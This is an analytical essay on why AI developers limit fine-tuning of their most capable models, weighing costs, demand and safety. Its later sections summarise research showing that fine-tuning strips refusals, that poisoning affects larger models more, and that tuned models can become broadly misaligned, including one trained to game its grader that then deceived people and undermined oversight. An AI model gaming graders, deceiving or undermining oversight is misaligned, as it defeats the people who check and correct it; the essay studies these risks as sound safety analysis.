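The claim about GPT-4 didn't hold for later flagships. Nine months after making it, OpenAI opened fine-tuning of the stronger GPT-4o to everyone and advertised the results. Price may have mattered more in the GPT-4 period, since few customers would pay much more for a smaller improvement. *Pricing Update* (AliciaFrame, 2024) lists Microsoft's charge for training GPT-4 at $80 per million tokens, ten times the charge for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The custom GPT-4 models that OpenAI's researchers trained for selected companies started at $2 million,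 according to The Decoder.

OpenAI had also recently recommended fine-tuning to businesses. Its 2025 report on AI in companies, which Sawers quotes, compared an ordinary GPT model to a shop-bought suit and a fine-tuned one to a tailored suit.

Outside opinion on the closure is divided. In a LinkedIn post that Sawers quotes, Rinat Abdullin, who runs an AI consultancy, largely agreed with OpenAI. He said fine-tuning works but requires too much money and time from both sellers and customers compared with better prompts and tools. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, thinks a few companies, such as the coding-tool makers Cursor and Cognition, train models more than ever, while everyone else works on the "harness", meaning the prompts, tools and tests around the model. Sawers was writing for Tessl, which sells tools for harness work and so had a commercial reason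 to favour it.

*The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) argues, by contrast, that the big developers now train their models for a handful of uses and for their own harnesses, which makes the models less general. Its example is the programmer Mario Zechner, who struggled to get models to behave as he wanted in Pi, an open-source harness. One programmer's experience is weak evidence of a trend, but if the problem is common, customers with other uses have more need to change the weights than before.

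### Does a tuned small model still beat a prompted large one?

The case for tuning small models looked strong in 2024, when *LoRA Land*, a technical report on 310 tuned models, claimed in its title that they rivalled GPT-4. Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4, so a customer now would want to compare a tuned small model with a current flagship.

The results from 2025 are mostly customers' success stories with reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) of o4-mini. SafetyKit, a content-moderation company, raised its F1 score from 86 to 90 per cent, according to VentureBeat's *You can now fine-tune your enterprise's own version of OpenAI's o4-mini*. F1 combines the share of violations a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Accordance AI improved a tax-analysis model by almost 40 per cent, Techzine reported.

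Neither figure compares the tuned model with a well-prompted newer flagship, which is the comparison OpenAI's email depends on. A four-point gain is useful to a moderation company, but the next generation of models could easily erase it. Cosine's lead with tuned GPT-4o disappeared within eight months.

In February 2026, when davevoutila announced Microsoft's extended support for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, he wrote that customers had run trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of the two models. Hundreds of companies evidently still found them worth paying for a year and a half after OpenAI had opened the models to fine-tuning. Some may have had a system that worked and not wanted to rebuild it.

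OpenAI's own decisions also affected the demand it reported. By May 2026 its best model for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) was a year old, so a customer had to choose between tuning an old model and prompting a much better one. Demand would have fallen in those conditions even if tuning GPT-5.5 would have been very useful. The email therefore shows lower demand for the fine-tuning OpenAI offered, but not necessarily for fine-tuning in general.

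### Many private models on shared machines

Each time a language model produces a token, the processor has to read the model's weights from memory. Providers batch many customers' requests so that one reading serves them all. This works for an ordinary model because every customer uses the same weights.

Giving each customer a private copy of a large model is inefficient. The simplest way to run a tuned model is to add the adapter to the base weights permanently, but *CaraServe* (2024) points out that *n* such models then need *n* full copies of the base model. Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems*, take 200 billion parameters as an average size for a general-purpose model. At one byte per parameter, each copy takes 200 gigabytes, so a thousand copies would take 200 terabytes and fill the memory of 2,500 processors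 with 80 gigabytes each. A copy used by only one shop would be idle for most of the day.

Keeping the adapters separate solves most of this. The server computes *Wx* for a whole batch with the shared weights, then adds each customer's small correction, *BAx*. *S-LoRA* (2023) reports serving thousands of adapters this way on a single processor with little overhead. *LoRA Land* ran 25 tuned versions of a small Mistral model on one processor for thousands of users. Jaiswal and colleagues estimate that an adapter takes about 1 per cent of the model's size, or 2 gigabytes in their example. At that size, a thousand customers would need 2 terabytes plus the shared model.

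OpenAI needed something like this even in the early days. OpenAI says that by April 2024, thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through its service. It could hardly have kept a full copy of each one loaded and ready to run.

Adapters still take extra computing time to run, and the extra time rises with the size of the model. Jaiswal and colleagues measured the effect of an adapter's rank, which is the width of its thin matrices (16 in the earlier LoRA example). On a 7-billion-parameter model spread over eight processors, a rank-128 adapter took 20 per cent longer than a rank-8 one to produce the first token. On a 70-billion-parameter model, the difference reached 45 per cent.

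Customers with large adapters also slow down customers with small ones, because the serving software sizes its calculations to the largest adapter in the batch. When the researchers served rank-8 and rank-128 adapters together, rank-8 requests near the slow end of the range took 84 per cent longer to start. Better scheduling helps, and the researchers' own system ran at the same speed with up to 50 per cent fewer processors.

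This might explain why Google Cloud set a lower limit on adapter size for Gemini 2.5 Pro than for 2.5 Flash. But it set the same limit for the older, smaller 2.0 Flash as for 2.5 Pro, so model size can't be the whole explanation.

Jaiswal and colleagues also analysed a week of real traffic from October 2025 at an unnamed company with more than a thousand adapters in use. For one of its base models, the five busiest adapters received over 70 per cent of the requests, and each of the others received well under 1 per cent. The busy adapters had enough traffic to justify their own servers, but the rest had to share, and demand for them rose and fell unpredictably.

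Many of those adapters served the company's own products, so outside customers may behave differently. If their traffic is similarly uneven, a developer has a good reason to offer flagship tuning by invitation. A few large customers would bring most of the revenue, and the developer could avoid reserving expensive machines for hundreds of small customers. OpenAI's private beta of RFT for GPT-5, with dozens of customers, appears to follow this approach.

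Serving costs are a weaker explanation for refusing to sell fine-tuning at any price. A developer can pass the cost on to customers, and published prices suggest that it became manageable. In November 2023 OpenAI cut the price of running tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo from eight times the ordinary price to three times. Its later markup for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 was only 50 per cent, the same as Google's for Gemini 3. Prices are only indirect evidence of costs, but OpenAI probably wouldn't have chosen such a low markup for its full-sized models if each tuned version had been very expensive to serve.

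A developer without enough processors to meet demand for its ordinary models loses sales whenever it sets machines aside for tuned ones. One participant in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* made the plausible guess that OpenAI had given up on fine-tuning until its new data centres gave it "some gpu power to spare".

### Tuning against a longer prompt

A customer's choice between tuning and prompting depends on how much prompt text the tuning replaces, because a tuned model costs more per token but uses fewer tokens per request.

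Suppose the shop can use either tuned or ordinary GPT-4o. Let *s* be the number of tokens in the ticket and a one-line prompt, *o* the number in the answer, and *P* the number of extra tokens of instructions and examples that the ordinary model needs. At OpenAI's prices per million tokens, a million tickets cost, in dollars:

tuned: 3.75*s* + 15*o*

untuned: 2.50(*s* + *P*) + 10*o*

The tuned and untuned models cost the same per ticket when *P* = 0.5*s* + 2*o*, where *P* is the number of extra prompt tokens the untuned model needs, *s* is the number of input tokens both models need, and *o* is the number of output tokens. With a 150-token ticket, a 20-token prompt and a 5-token answer, *P* is 95. A single sample ticket is longer than that, so tuning is cheaper per ticket if the untuned model needs even one sample. If the shop needs 2,000 extra tokens for team descriptions and a dozen sample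 tickets, tuning saves about half a cent per ticket, which recovers the $4.50 cost of training on 400 tickets after 945 tickets.

Providers have since made long prompts cheaper through caching, a discount on text that the model has recently processed. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* lists cached input for GPT-4o at half price. Newer small models are also far cheaper. These are the costs of sorting 100,000 tickets, with prices for GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, from the price list that OpenAI published in August 2026:

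| Option | Cost |
|---|---|
| Tuned GPT-4o, short prompt | $71 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, 2,000 extra tokens | $548 |
| The same, with caching | $298 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, 2,000 extra tokens | $44 |
| The same, with caching | $8 |

The Luna figures assume that the model answers without reasoning first, and they leave out the small charge for storing text in the cache. Every 100 tokens of reasoning per ticket would add $12, so with caching Luna would need more than 500 reasoning tokens per ticket to cost as much as tuned GPT-4o.

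OpenAI's email was therefore right about cost for a customer like the shop, but the saving comes mostly from the cheaper model. If OpenAI let the shop tune Luna at the usual 1.5 times the price, the bill would be about $6 instead of $8. At that level, cost matters little in deciding whether to tune, and the decision depends on whether the tuned model is more accurate or faster.

At the top of the range, by contrast, prices rose. GPT-5.1 cost $1.25 per million input tokens, and GPT-5.6 Sol cost $4 at a promotional price. The participants in OpenAI's forum who complained about "huge hikes" in 2026 were right that prices had risen sharply. A customer who needs a flagship's abilities on a narrow task can still save a lot of money by tuning a smaller model, which is how Anthropic sold tuned Haiku in 2024.

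### Models that reason before they answer

A more technical obstacle applies to reasoning models. Given a prompt *x*, such a model writes hidden reasoning *r* and then an answer *a*. Its chance of giving the right answer is a sum over all the lines of reasoning it might write:

p(*a* | *x*) = Σ p(*r* | *x*) · p(*a* | *x*, *r*)

A supervised fine-tuning file contains only prompts and answers, so training on it improves the answers the model gives without reasoning first. This is why Google advises turning reasoning off or down in a tuned Gemini model.

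The accountant with the difficult tax questions could lose a lot of accuracy. Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of her questions correctly with reasoning and 55 per cent without. SFT might raise its accuracy without reasoning to 70 per cent, but she would then have paid for a model that answers faster and less accurately than the original does with reasoning.

RFT would keep the reasoning, but the model has to generate a lot of text during training. Three passes over 400 of the accountant's questions, with eight attempts at each question per pass, come to 9,600 attempts. At 1,000 tokens per attempt, the model would generate 9.6 million tokens, while SFT on the shop's 400 tickets processes only 180,000.

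OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* sets the price for o4-mini at $100 per hour of training, plus the usual price of any OpenAI model used as a grader. In its example, a six-hour job includes four hours of training, so the customer pays $400. Harder problems cost more because the model reasons for longer, and a grader that reasons can take ten times as long as one that doesn't. Microsoft pauses a job when its total cost reaches $5,000, and the customer can then resume it with no further limit.

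Fine-tuning also takes the customer's time. Microsoft advises customers to put a disproportionate share of their effort into the grader, because the model will learn whatever the grader rewards. It also recommends checking that the grader works on o4-mini before moving to larger models. This is a good reason to offer a small model first, since most early attempts will contain mistakes that are cheaper to find on a small model. Following this advice also requires access to a larger model when the customer is ready for one, which only invited customers had.

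Price doesn't seem to rule out fine-tuning flagship models. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible* described $100 an hour as "not that expensive". At GPT-5.6 Sol's price of $20 per million output tokens, the 9.6 million tokens in the accountant's example would cost $192. Training adds to that, and a real job might need many more attempts, but a law firm or a bank would readily pay several times as much.

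The difficulty of tuning reasoning models helps explain why OpenAI's choice moved towards older models, since SFT no longer suited its strongest ones. It doesn't explain a preference for smaller models, because o3 and o4-mini are both reasoning models and OpenAI could have offered RFT for both.

### How long a tuned model lasts

A tuned model stops working when the provider shuts down its base model, so the customer has to recover the cost of tuning before then. Training usually costs much less than the staff time spent labelling examples, testing the model and fitting it into existing software.

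A company that spends $6,000 tuning a model and saves $400 a month by using it breaks even after 15 months. Customers who tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo when OpenAI opened it to fine-tuning in August 2023 could use their models for 38 months, until OpenAI shut them down in October 2026. Over that period, this company would have come out $9,200 ahead. GPT-5 was on sale for 16 months. If OpenAI had opened it to fine-tuning 99 days after release, as it did with GPT-4o, customers would have had about 13 months to use their tuned models, and the company would have lost roughly $800. After the closure, one forum participant asked whether the money spent on tuning GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted once OpenAI retired it.

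Fast replacement of models also reduces the developer's return on fine-tuning. For each new model, the developer has to adapt the training software, choose default settings and test how tuning affects safety, and then has fewer months to sell fine-tuning on that model. The developer also has to keep a model running once customers have tuned it. OpenAI kept tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo running long after almost every customer had a better option.

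Short product lives may therefore have contributed to the closure of the service, but they don't explain the preference for older or smaller models. An older model has less time left, so a customer who cares about product life should want to tune the newest one as soon as it comes out. Smaller models don't necessarily last longer either, since OpenAI gave GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano the same shutdown date, 11 December 2026.

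### What a flagship might give away

Developers may also fear that tuning would reveal something about how their best models work. They did not mention this among the reasons they gave customers, so this is an inference.

A fine-tuning service lets customers change what the model reveals, even though the provider keeps the weights. Competitors could use a flagship model's hidden reasoning to train their own models. With reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT), a customer could try to reward the model for writing its full reasoning into the visible answer. The provider can screen for this, but it might miss a grader that rewards the behaviour indirectly. Microsoft's service already shows customers the average number of reasoning tokens the model uses at each stage of training.

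The customers who would gain most from fine-tuning a flagship model are also likely to be the developer's competitors. Cursor and Cognition both sell coding tools, as OpenAI does, and a flagship model trained on their customers' work could help them win business from OpenAI. The large developers' terms generally forbid customers to use model outputs to build rival models, but this is hard to enforce once the data have left the provider. Invitation-only access would let a developer choose customers it trusts or doesn't compete with.

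There is only limited evidence that developers withhold fine-tuning to stop customers from extracting a model's method of reasoning. OpenAI let any verified organisation use reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) on o4-mini, which it had released together with o3. That would have been a strange decision if extraction had been its main fear. A competitor can also collect answers from a flagship model without fine-tuning it, so withholding fine-tuning blocks only one of several routes to extraction.

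### The trouble with GPT-5 nano

GPT-5 nano is a useful test of these reasons because most of them would lead us to expect OpenAI to have offered fine-tuning for it. At $0.05 per million input tokens, it was one of the cheapest models OpenAI sold, and its adapters would have been small. As the weakest model of its generation, it also had the most room to improve. One customer who had been using a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano for fast classification complained that GPT-5 nano couldn't do the job properly without fine-tuning.

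The problem with reasoning models applies to GPT-5 nano too, since the whole GPT-5 family can reason. But people mostly use nano for simple, high-volume work, where they lose little by switching reasoning off. Google had opened Gemini 2.5 Flash to SFT on this basis before GPT-5 came out. OpenAI could also have offered RFT, as it did for o4-mini.

Low revenue is a better explanation. A 50 per cent markup on a trillion input tokens would have brought OpenAI $1.25 million for GPT-4o but only $25,000 for GPT-5 nano. That would hardly pay for the engineers who keep a fine-tuning service running, however cheap the model is to serve. But OpenAI had opened GPT-4.1 nano, another very cheap model, to fine-tuning only three months before it released GPT-5 nano, so if low revenue was the reason, something must have changed in the summer of 2025.

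## Is a more capable model more dangerous to open to fine-tuning?

Cost and low demand don't fully explain why developers keep their best models closed to customers who would pay to tune them. Safety is the other obvious candidate. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning can weaken that training, and a model that has stopped refusing will give whatever help it is able to give. A flagship is able to give the most, so the same loss of safeguards should do more damage there than in a small or old model. As a formula:

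expected harm = *p* × *H*

Here *p* is the chance that a customer ends up with a tuned model whose safeguards don't work, and *H* is the harm that people can then do with it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a malicious customer has a 10 per cent chance of getting a model fine-tuned for harm past the provider's checks. He could do $20,000 of damage with a small model and $1 million with the flagship. The expected harm is then $2,000 for the small model and $100,000 for the flagship. To make the flagship as safe to open to fine-tuning as the small model, the provider would have to cut his chance of success with the flagship to 0.2 per cent.

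The example assumes that *p* is the same for both models and that the customer can't get similar help elsewhere. Neither assumption is safe.

### How easily refusals disappear

The first step of the argument is well supported. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo within two months of OpenAI opening it to fine-tuning. They gave the model 330 harmful requests before and after tuning and had GPT-4 grade the answers. The share of answers that got the worst grade rose from 1.8 per cent before tuning to 88.8 per cent after training on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents.

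Harmless examples also did damage, though less. Tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, raised the share of worst-grade answers from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent. Tuning it on Dolly, a similar collection, raised the share from 4.5 to 23.9 per cent. An open-weight Llama 2 model started with better scores but also got worse after tuning on either collection.

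Newer open-weight models have the same weakness. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was enough to make a Llama 3 model comply with 75.4 per cent of harmful requests. Two versions with additional safety training complied with none before fine-tuning, and with 85.7 and 59.6 per cent afterwards. Fine-tuning did much less damage to skills the researchers had taught the models, such as answering science questions. These tests changed all of the model's weights, whereas fine-tuning services often train only an adapter, so the figures may overstate the effect of a customer's fine-tuning.

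Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested whether harmless data makes a model less safe because of its content or because of the training procedure itself. They first tuned a small Llama model on answers written by people, then on the same questions with answers written by the model. Safety fell much less in the second case, although the training procedure was the same. The damage therefore comes mostly from new content that pulls the weights away from where safety training left them.

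The size of the damage is hard to predict. Fraser and colleagues trained the same Llama model five times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. After four passes through the data, the model fulfilled between 73 and 82 per cent of unsafe requests, depending on the run.

This matters little for the shop with the support tickets if the model only outputs the name of a team. It matters more if the model writes replies, because anyone who contacts the shop can then send the model requests. The shop would have no reason to suspect a problem, since nothing in its 500 tickets was harmful.

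### Do larger models learn harm faster?

The best evidence suggests that larger models resist harmful training less well than smaller ones, so a lower *p* is unlikely to make up for a higher *H*. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, and scored how much harmful behaviour each model had picked up. Each training set had 5,000 examples, at most 2 per cent of them harmful.

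Larger models mostly learned more of the unwanted behaviour from fine-tuning. After five passes through the fine-tuning data, a model with ten times as many parameters gained about 0.15 more on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, assuming the regression uses natural logarithms, as is usual. The trend was also statistically significant for political bias. Larger models also learned more hidden behaviour that appears only under a certain condition, but that result could have been chance.

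One family, Google's Gemma 2, showed the reverse, with larger versions learning less harm. Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation may be part of the reason, or that the smallest Gemma 2 was unusually vulnerable. Either way, size alone doesn't determine how vulnerable a model is, and a developer might find a way to train large models that better resist harmful fine-tuning.

The harmfulness score also mixes *p* with *H*, because an answer scores higher for being specific and convincing as well as for not refusing. A larger model could therefore score higher because it lost more of its refusals, or because it lost the same amount and writes better answers. Bowen and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning removes safety training more easily from larger models or whether larger models just learn everything faster from fewer examples. This makes little difference to the safety argument,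 since expected harm goes up in both cases.

### Harm that nobody trained for

Fine-tuning can make a model stop refusing harmful requests. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that it can also make a model give harmful answers to innocent questions. They trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

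*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear in controls where the training code was secure, or where the examples presented the insecure code as educational. So the flaws alone didn't cause it, and what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions seems to have mattered too.

The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues reported 20 per cent misaligned answers on eight questions they had picked because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6 per cent on the 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

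*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found the same effect outside code. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Wrong advice in any one field made the model broadly misaligned, and correct advice did not. Asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice, and subtle errors are also harder to screen out.

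Wang and colleagues got similar results with reinforcement learning on the small reasoning model o3-mini, using a grader that rewarded wrong answers. In a more realistic test, training taught a model to game its grader on real coding tasks. The model did not become broadly misaligned, but it deceived people more often and was more likely to undermine oversight. A customer who writes a careless grader for RFT could produce something like this by accident.

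Schreiber and Goldstein tested whether model size matters. They tuned each of 12 open-weight models once on secure code and once on insecure code, then repeated the experiment with a second random starting point. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 10 for alignment. The gap in scores between the secure and insecure versions measures how far the effect of the insecure code spread to other behaviour. They also repeated the original experiment on GPT-4o.

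| Model | Parameters | Gap, first run | Gap, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| GPT-4o | About 200 billion (outside estimate) | 2.38 | – |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
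| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | No effect | No effect |

Only models above 200 billion parameters showed the effect every time. Size explained 45 per cent of the variation between models, but that result depends on a handful of very large ones, and the size of GPT-4o is a guess. An earlier study of models with up to 32 billion parameters found a weak trend in the opposite direction, which could have been due to chance.

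All 12 models became misaligned when trained on reckless medical advice, and the link between size and misalignment was stronger. So even a small model can become misaligned if the training data is bad enough. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) also found high misalignment rates of 26.8 per cent for models tuned on medicine, 27.3 per cent for sports and 34.5 per cent for finance.

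Emergent misalignment is a rather weak reason to withhold flagships, because the provider can do a lot to reduce it. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the insecure coding task before the misalignment appeared. Stopping training at the right moment avoided the misalignment and kept, on average, 93 per cent of what the model had learned. The provider could do this, but OpenAI's customers couldn't easily, because OpenAI saves a copy only at the end of each pass through the data, and in these experiments the right moment came partway through the first pass. Schreiber and Goldstein also tuned GPT-4o with a much smaller step size, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment and barely reduced task performance.

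The damage is also reversible. Wang and colleagues found that 200 good examples were enough to retrain a misaligned GPT-4o and remove the misalignment. Training on flawed data written by people, rather than deliberately wrong data generated by a model, caused broad misalignment only in special cases. An ordinary company with a few mistakes in its training data probably faces little risk.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have treated the discovery as a reason to keep large models closed to fine-tuning, at least at first. Two months after Betley and colleagues published their results, it offered fine-tuning for the full-sized GPT-4.1 on the day it released the model.

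### What a model can do once it stops refusing

Another claim in the argument is that *H* depends on a model's existing ability. OpenAI tested something close to this before it released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. It would not be able to take the weights back or control what people did with them, so it wanted to know how dangerous someone could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as an attacker with expert skills, OpenAI's own training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

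They first trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing, which cut its refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero and left its general abilities intact. Then they tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

The tuned model's biology scores rose substantially. Much of the rise came from the model no longer refusing and using a web browser better, and some came from greater skill in biology. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four main biology tests and did worse on the other three. On further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

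The same effort produced almost no improvement in hacking. The tuned model did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. Without hints, neither it nor o3 completed any of the exercises that simulate an attack on a whole network. Wallace and colleagues attributed most failures to poor general skills. The model managed its time badly, gave up too early and misused its tools.

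These results support the argument's claim about ability, because even a well-funded attacker mostly got the ability already in the model, with the refusals removed. A customer of a fine-tuning service would have a smaller budget and less control, so the untuned flagship's ability is a reasonable first estimate of *H*.

The hacking result may not hold for later models. If weak general skills held gpt-oss back, a model that is better at long tasks could gain much more from the same training. *H* would then rise faster than the model's general ability.

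Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other models that attackers could already use, because a new model adds little danger if an equally useful one is available. The formula can include this. Let *A* be the harm that the malicious customer could do with the best alternative, such as an open-weight model or a flagship that he has tricked into answering. If his attempt to tune the flagship fails, he falls back on the alternative. The harm that the fine-tuning service adds is then:

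added harm = *p* × (*H* − *A*), or zero if *A* is larger than *H*

If the alternative would let him do $900,000 of damage, opening the flagship adds $10,000 of expected harm instead of $100,000, using the same invented numbers as before. Opening the small model adds none, because he would never choose it.

This version of the argument fits o4-mini well. Wallace and colleagues trained both o4-mini and gpt-oss to stop refusing and found that they did about equally well in biology. Once anyone could download gpt-oss, keeping o4-mini closed to fine-tuning added little safety, at least in biology. GPT-5 was stronger than either, so opening it could still have added some harm. But by this reasoning OpenAI had hardly any safety reason to withhold GPT-5 nano.

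### What screening and testing can catch

Providers can also lower *p*. They can screen the training file, test the tuned model and watch how the customer uses it.

Screening of fine-tuning data was poor in 2023. When Qi and colleagues ran 100 harmful training examples through OpenAI's general moderation tool, it flagged 17 per cent of the requests and 21 per cent of the answers. GPT-4 labelled all 100 as harmful when they asked it to judge them, so a better filter was already possible. Such a filter still requires the provider to inspect data that customers may want to keep private.

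Filters can't stop harmless data from weakening a model's safety training, because the file contains nothing to flag. A provider can instead add safety examples to every customer's file. Qi and colleagues tested this by tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset. Tuning without safety examples raised the share of answers graded most harmful from 5.5 per cent to 31.8 per cent. Adding them reduced the share to about 20 per cent, still far above the rate before tuning.

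Testing the finished model addresses this problem more directly because it measures what the model does, whatever the cause. When Bowen and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on data with a small share of harmful answers, OpenAI's tests flagged both tuned models, and OpenAI disabled them. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had no such tests at the time, and their tuned versions gave moderately harmful answers.

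Fraser and colleagues had an even more encouraging result when they tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service on the same harmless datasets that had made the small open-weight models much less safe. The tuned model was *less* likely than the original to fulfil unsafe requests. OpenAI's log recorded a safety test, but the researchers couldn't tell whether OpenAI had also changed the training or was filtering the answers. OpenAI's monitoring also triggered a warning partway through the experiment for generating political campaign material, almost certainly because of the questions in the researchers' safety test.

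Safety tests can catch only the problems they are designed to detect. GPT-4o learned a strong political bias from Bowen and colleagues' data, and the fine-tuned model passed OpenAI's checks. OpenAI's tests also have no separate category for biological weapons or hacking, where the difference between a flagship and a small model matters most. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to evade providers' checks, and at least one method worked on GPT-4 but failed on the less capable GPT-3.5.

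Checks help, but they don't remove the difference between models. If better checks cut the malicious customer's chance of getting past them from 10 per cent to 1 per cent for both models, the expected harm in the first example falls to $10,000 for the flagship and $200 for the small model, so the flagship is still 50 times as dangerous. A cautious provider might accept a 1 per cent failure rate for the small model but not for the flagship.

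### Harms that don't need a flagship

For many kinds of harm, such as insults and threats, *H* hardly depends on the model. Fraser and colleagues tuned a Mistral model with only 7 billion parameters on harmless data, and it then wrote abuse and a death threat that Google's toxicity detector rated at about 0.9 out of 1. A flagship model might write a more elegant threat, but it would not harm the victim more.

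The safety argument for withholding a developer's flagship model from fine-tuning is strongest for the few harms where lack of skill is what stops people, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended network. Withholding it would do little to prevent abuse, spam or simple fraud if the developer still let everyone fine-tune a small model.

Older models may also have weaker safeguards. In 2024, a customer would have found it easier to make a harmful model from GPT-4 than from GPT-4o, because OpenAI tested only the tuned versions of the newer model. Suppose, hypothetically, that a harmful version of an old model could do $200,000 of damage and has a 30 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards, while a harmful version of the flagship could do $1 million of damage and has a 1 per cent chance. The expected harm is $60,000 for the old model and $10,000 for the flagship,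 so opening only the old model would be the more dangerous policy. The provider could fix this by running its newer tests on the older model too, which should cost much less than withholding the flagship.

### Does waiting help?

A frontier model keeps its abilities after newer models surpass it, so if it was too dangerous to open to fine-tuning at release, it's fair to ask why it would be safe a year later.

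The better answer is that *A* rises as open-weight models and other alternatives improve, so the old flagship adds less to what an attacker could already do. In the example, its added harm falls from $10,000 to zero once the alternative can also do $1 million of damage. The provider also has time to learn how people misuse the model and to improve its tests.

But a rising *A* also means that the world has become more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues warn that each open-weight release can look harmless next to the one before, while the whole series moves towards a dangerous level. They conclude that developers should also consider a model's absolute risk. By that standard, a delay makes sense only if someone uses the time to build better defences.

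OpenAI's delays in opening models to fine-tuning don't look like safety waiting periods. OpenAI took 99 days to open GPT-4o, opened the stronger GPT-4.1 immediately, and never opened o3. If it had needed a fixed amount of time to study each new flagship, the delays would have been more regular, and it would eventually have opened o3.

### What developers have said

Developers have said little about safety as a reason to withhold fine-tuning. OpenAI came closest in 2023, when it made wider access to GPT-4 fine-tuning depend on improvements in quality and safety. Qi and colleagues had told OpenAI about their results before publishing them that October, so OpenAI knew how easily fine-tuning could remove its safeguards when it limited GPT-4 fine-tuning to applicants. That may have influenced the decision, but OpenAI did not say so.

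By August 2024, when OpenAI opened GPT-4o fine-tuning to every paying customer, it was presenting safety as a problem it could manage. It described "layered safety mitigations" and did not mention the model's risk rating. When it later closed the service, it gave lower demand as the reason rather than safety.

Anthropic likewise mentioned safety only to reassure customers of its Claude 3 Haiku fine-tuning service, and it didn't explain in its announcement why it left out Sonnet and Opus. If the tuning technique preserved safety, as Anthropic claimed, the company could presumably have used it on the larger models too, unless it considered even a small chance of failure unacceptable in those models.

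The clearest link between a risk rating and fine-tuning comes from a model whose weights OpenAI released. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is "High" in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help towards making a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports on whether an attacker could reach that level by fine-tuning the model. OpenAI's internal safety advisers reviewed the experiments by Wallace and colleagues and concluded that the tuned model stayed below High in both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI therefore considers ratings and fine-tuning together, at least for models it can't control after release.

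### Do the risk ratings match the record?

OpenAI's ratings match its decisions in one important respect. Every model it opened to ordinary customers for fine-tuning came before its first High rating in biology. Bowen and colleagues note that GPT-4o was the first OpenAI model to reach "medium", a rating it got for its ability to persuade people. OpenAI rated it low in biology and cybersecurity. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on the web, as High in biology, and three weeks later it did the same with the reasoning version of GPT-5. From then on, it let only invited customers fine-tune its new models.

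This is what one would expect from the safety argument. Inviting customers lowers *p*, because OpenAI knows who they are and can watch a few dozen companies much more closely than thousands. It could therefore accept a higher *H* from them than from the public.

The ratings are a weaker explanation for why OpenAI never opened models rated below High, such as o3 and GPT-4.5, to fine-tuning. They also don't easily explain why it kept GPT-5 nano closed, unless OpenAI preferred one rule for the whole GPT-5 family to a separate safety review for each size.

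Google's decisions fit the safety explanation less well. It reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early-warning level for cyberattacks, though not the danger threshold, and opened the model to fine-tuning anyway. A year later it had opened Gemini 3.5 Flash but not Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the two score almost the same in general ability. If Google was worried about what a tuned Pro model could do, it should have been nearly as worried about Flash.

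The danger of opening a more capable model to fine-tuning is clearer for Anthropic's larger models than for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any earlier Claude because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Opening Opus 4 to fine-tuning would have put those protections at risk. But Anthropic had released Claude 3.5 Haiku under the same safety level as Claude 3 Haiku, and it opened only Claude 3 Haiku to fine-tuning.

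## What do customers and researchers use instead, and what do they lose?

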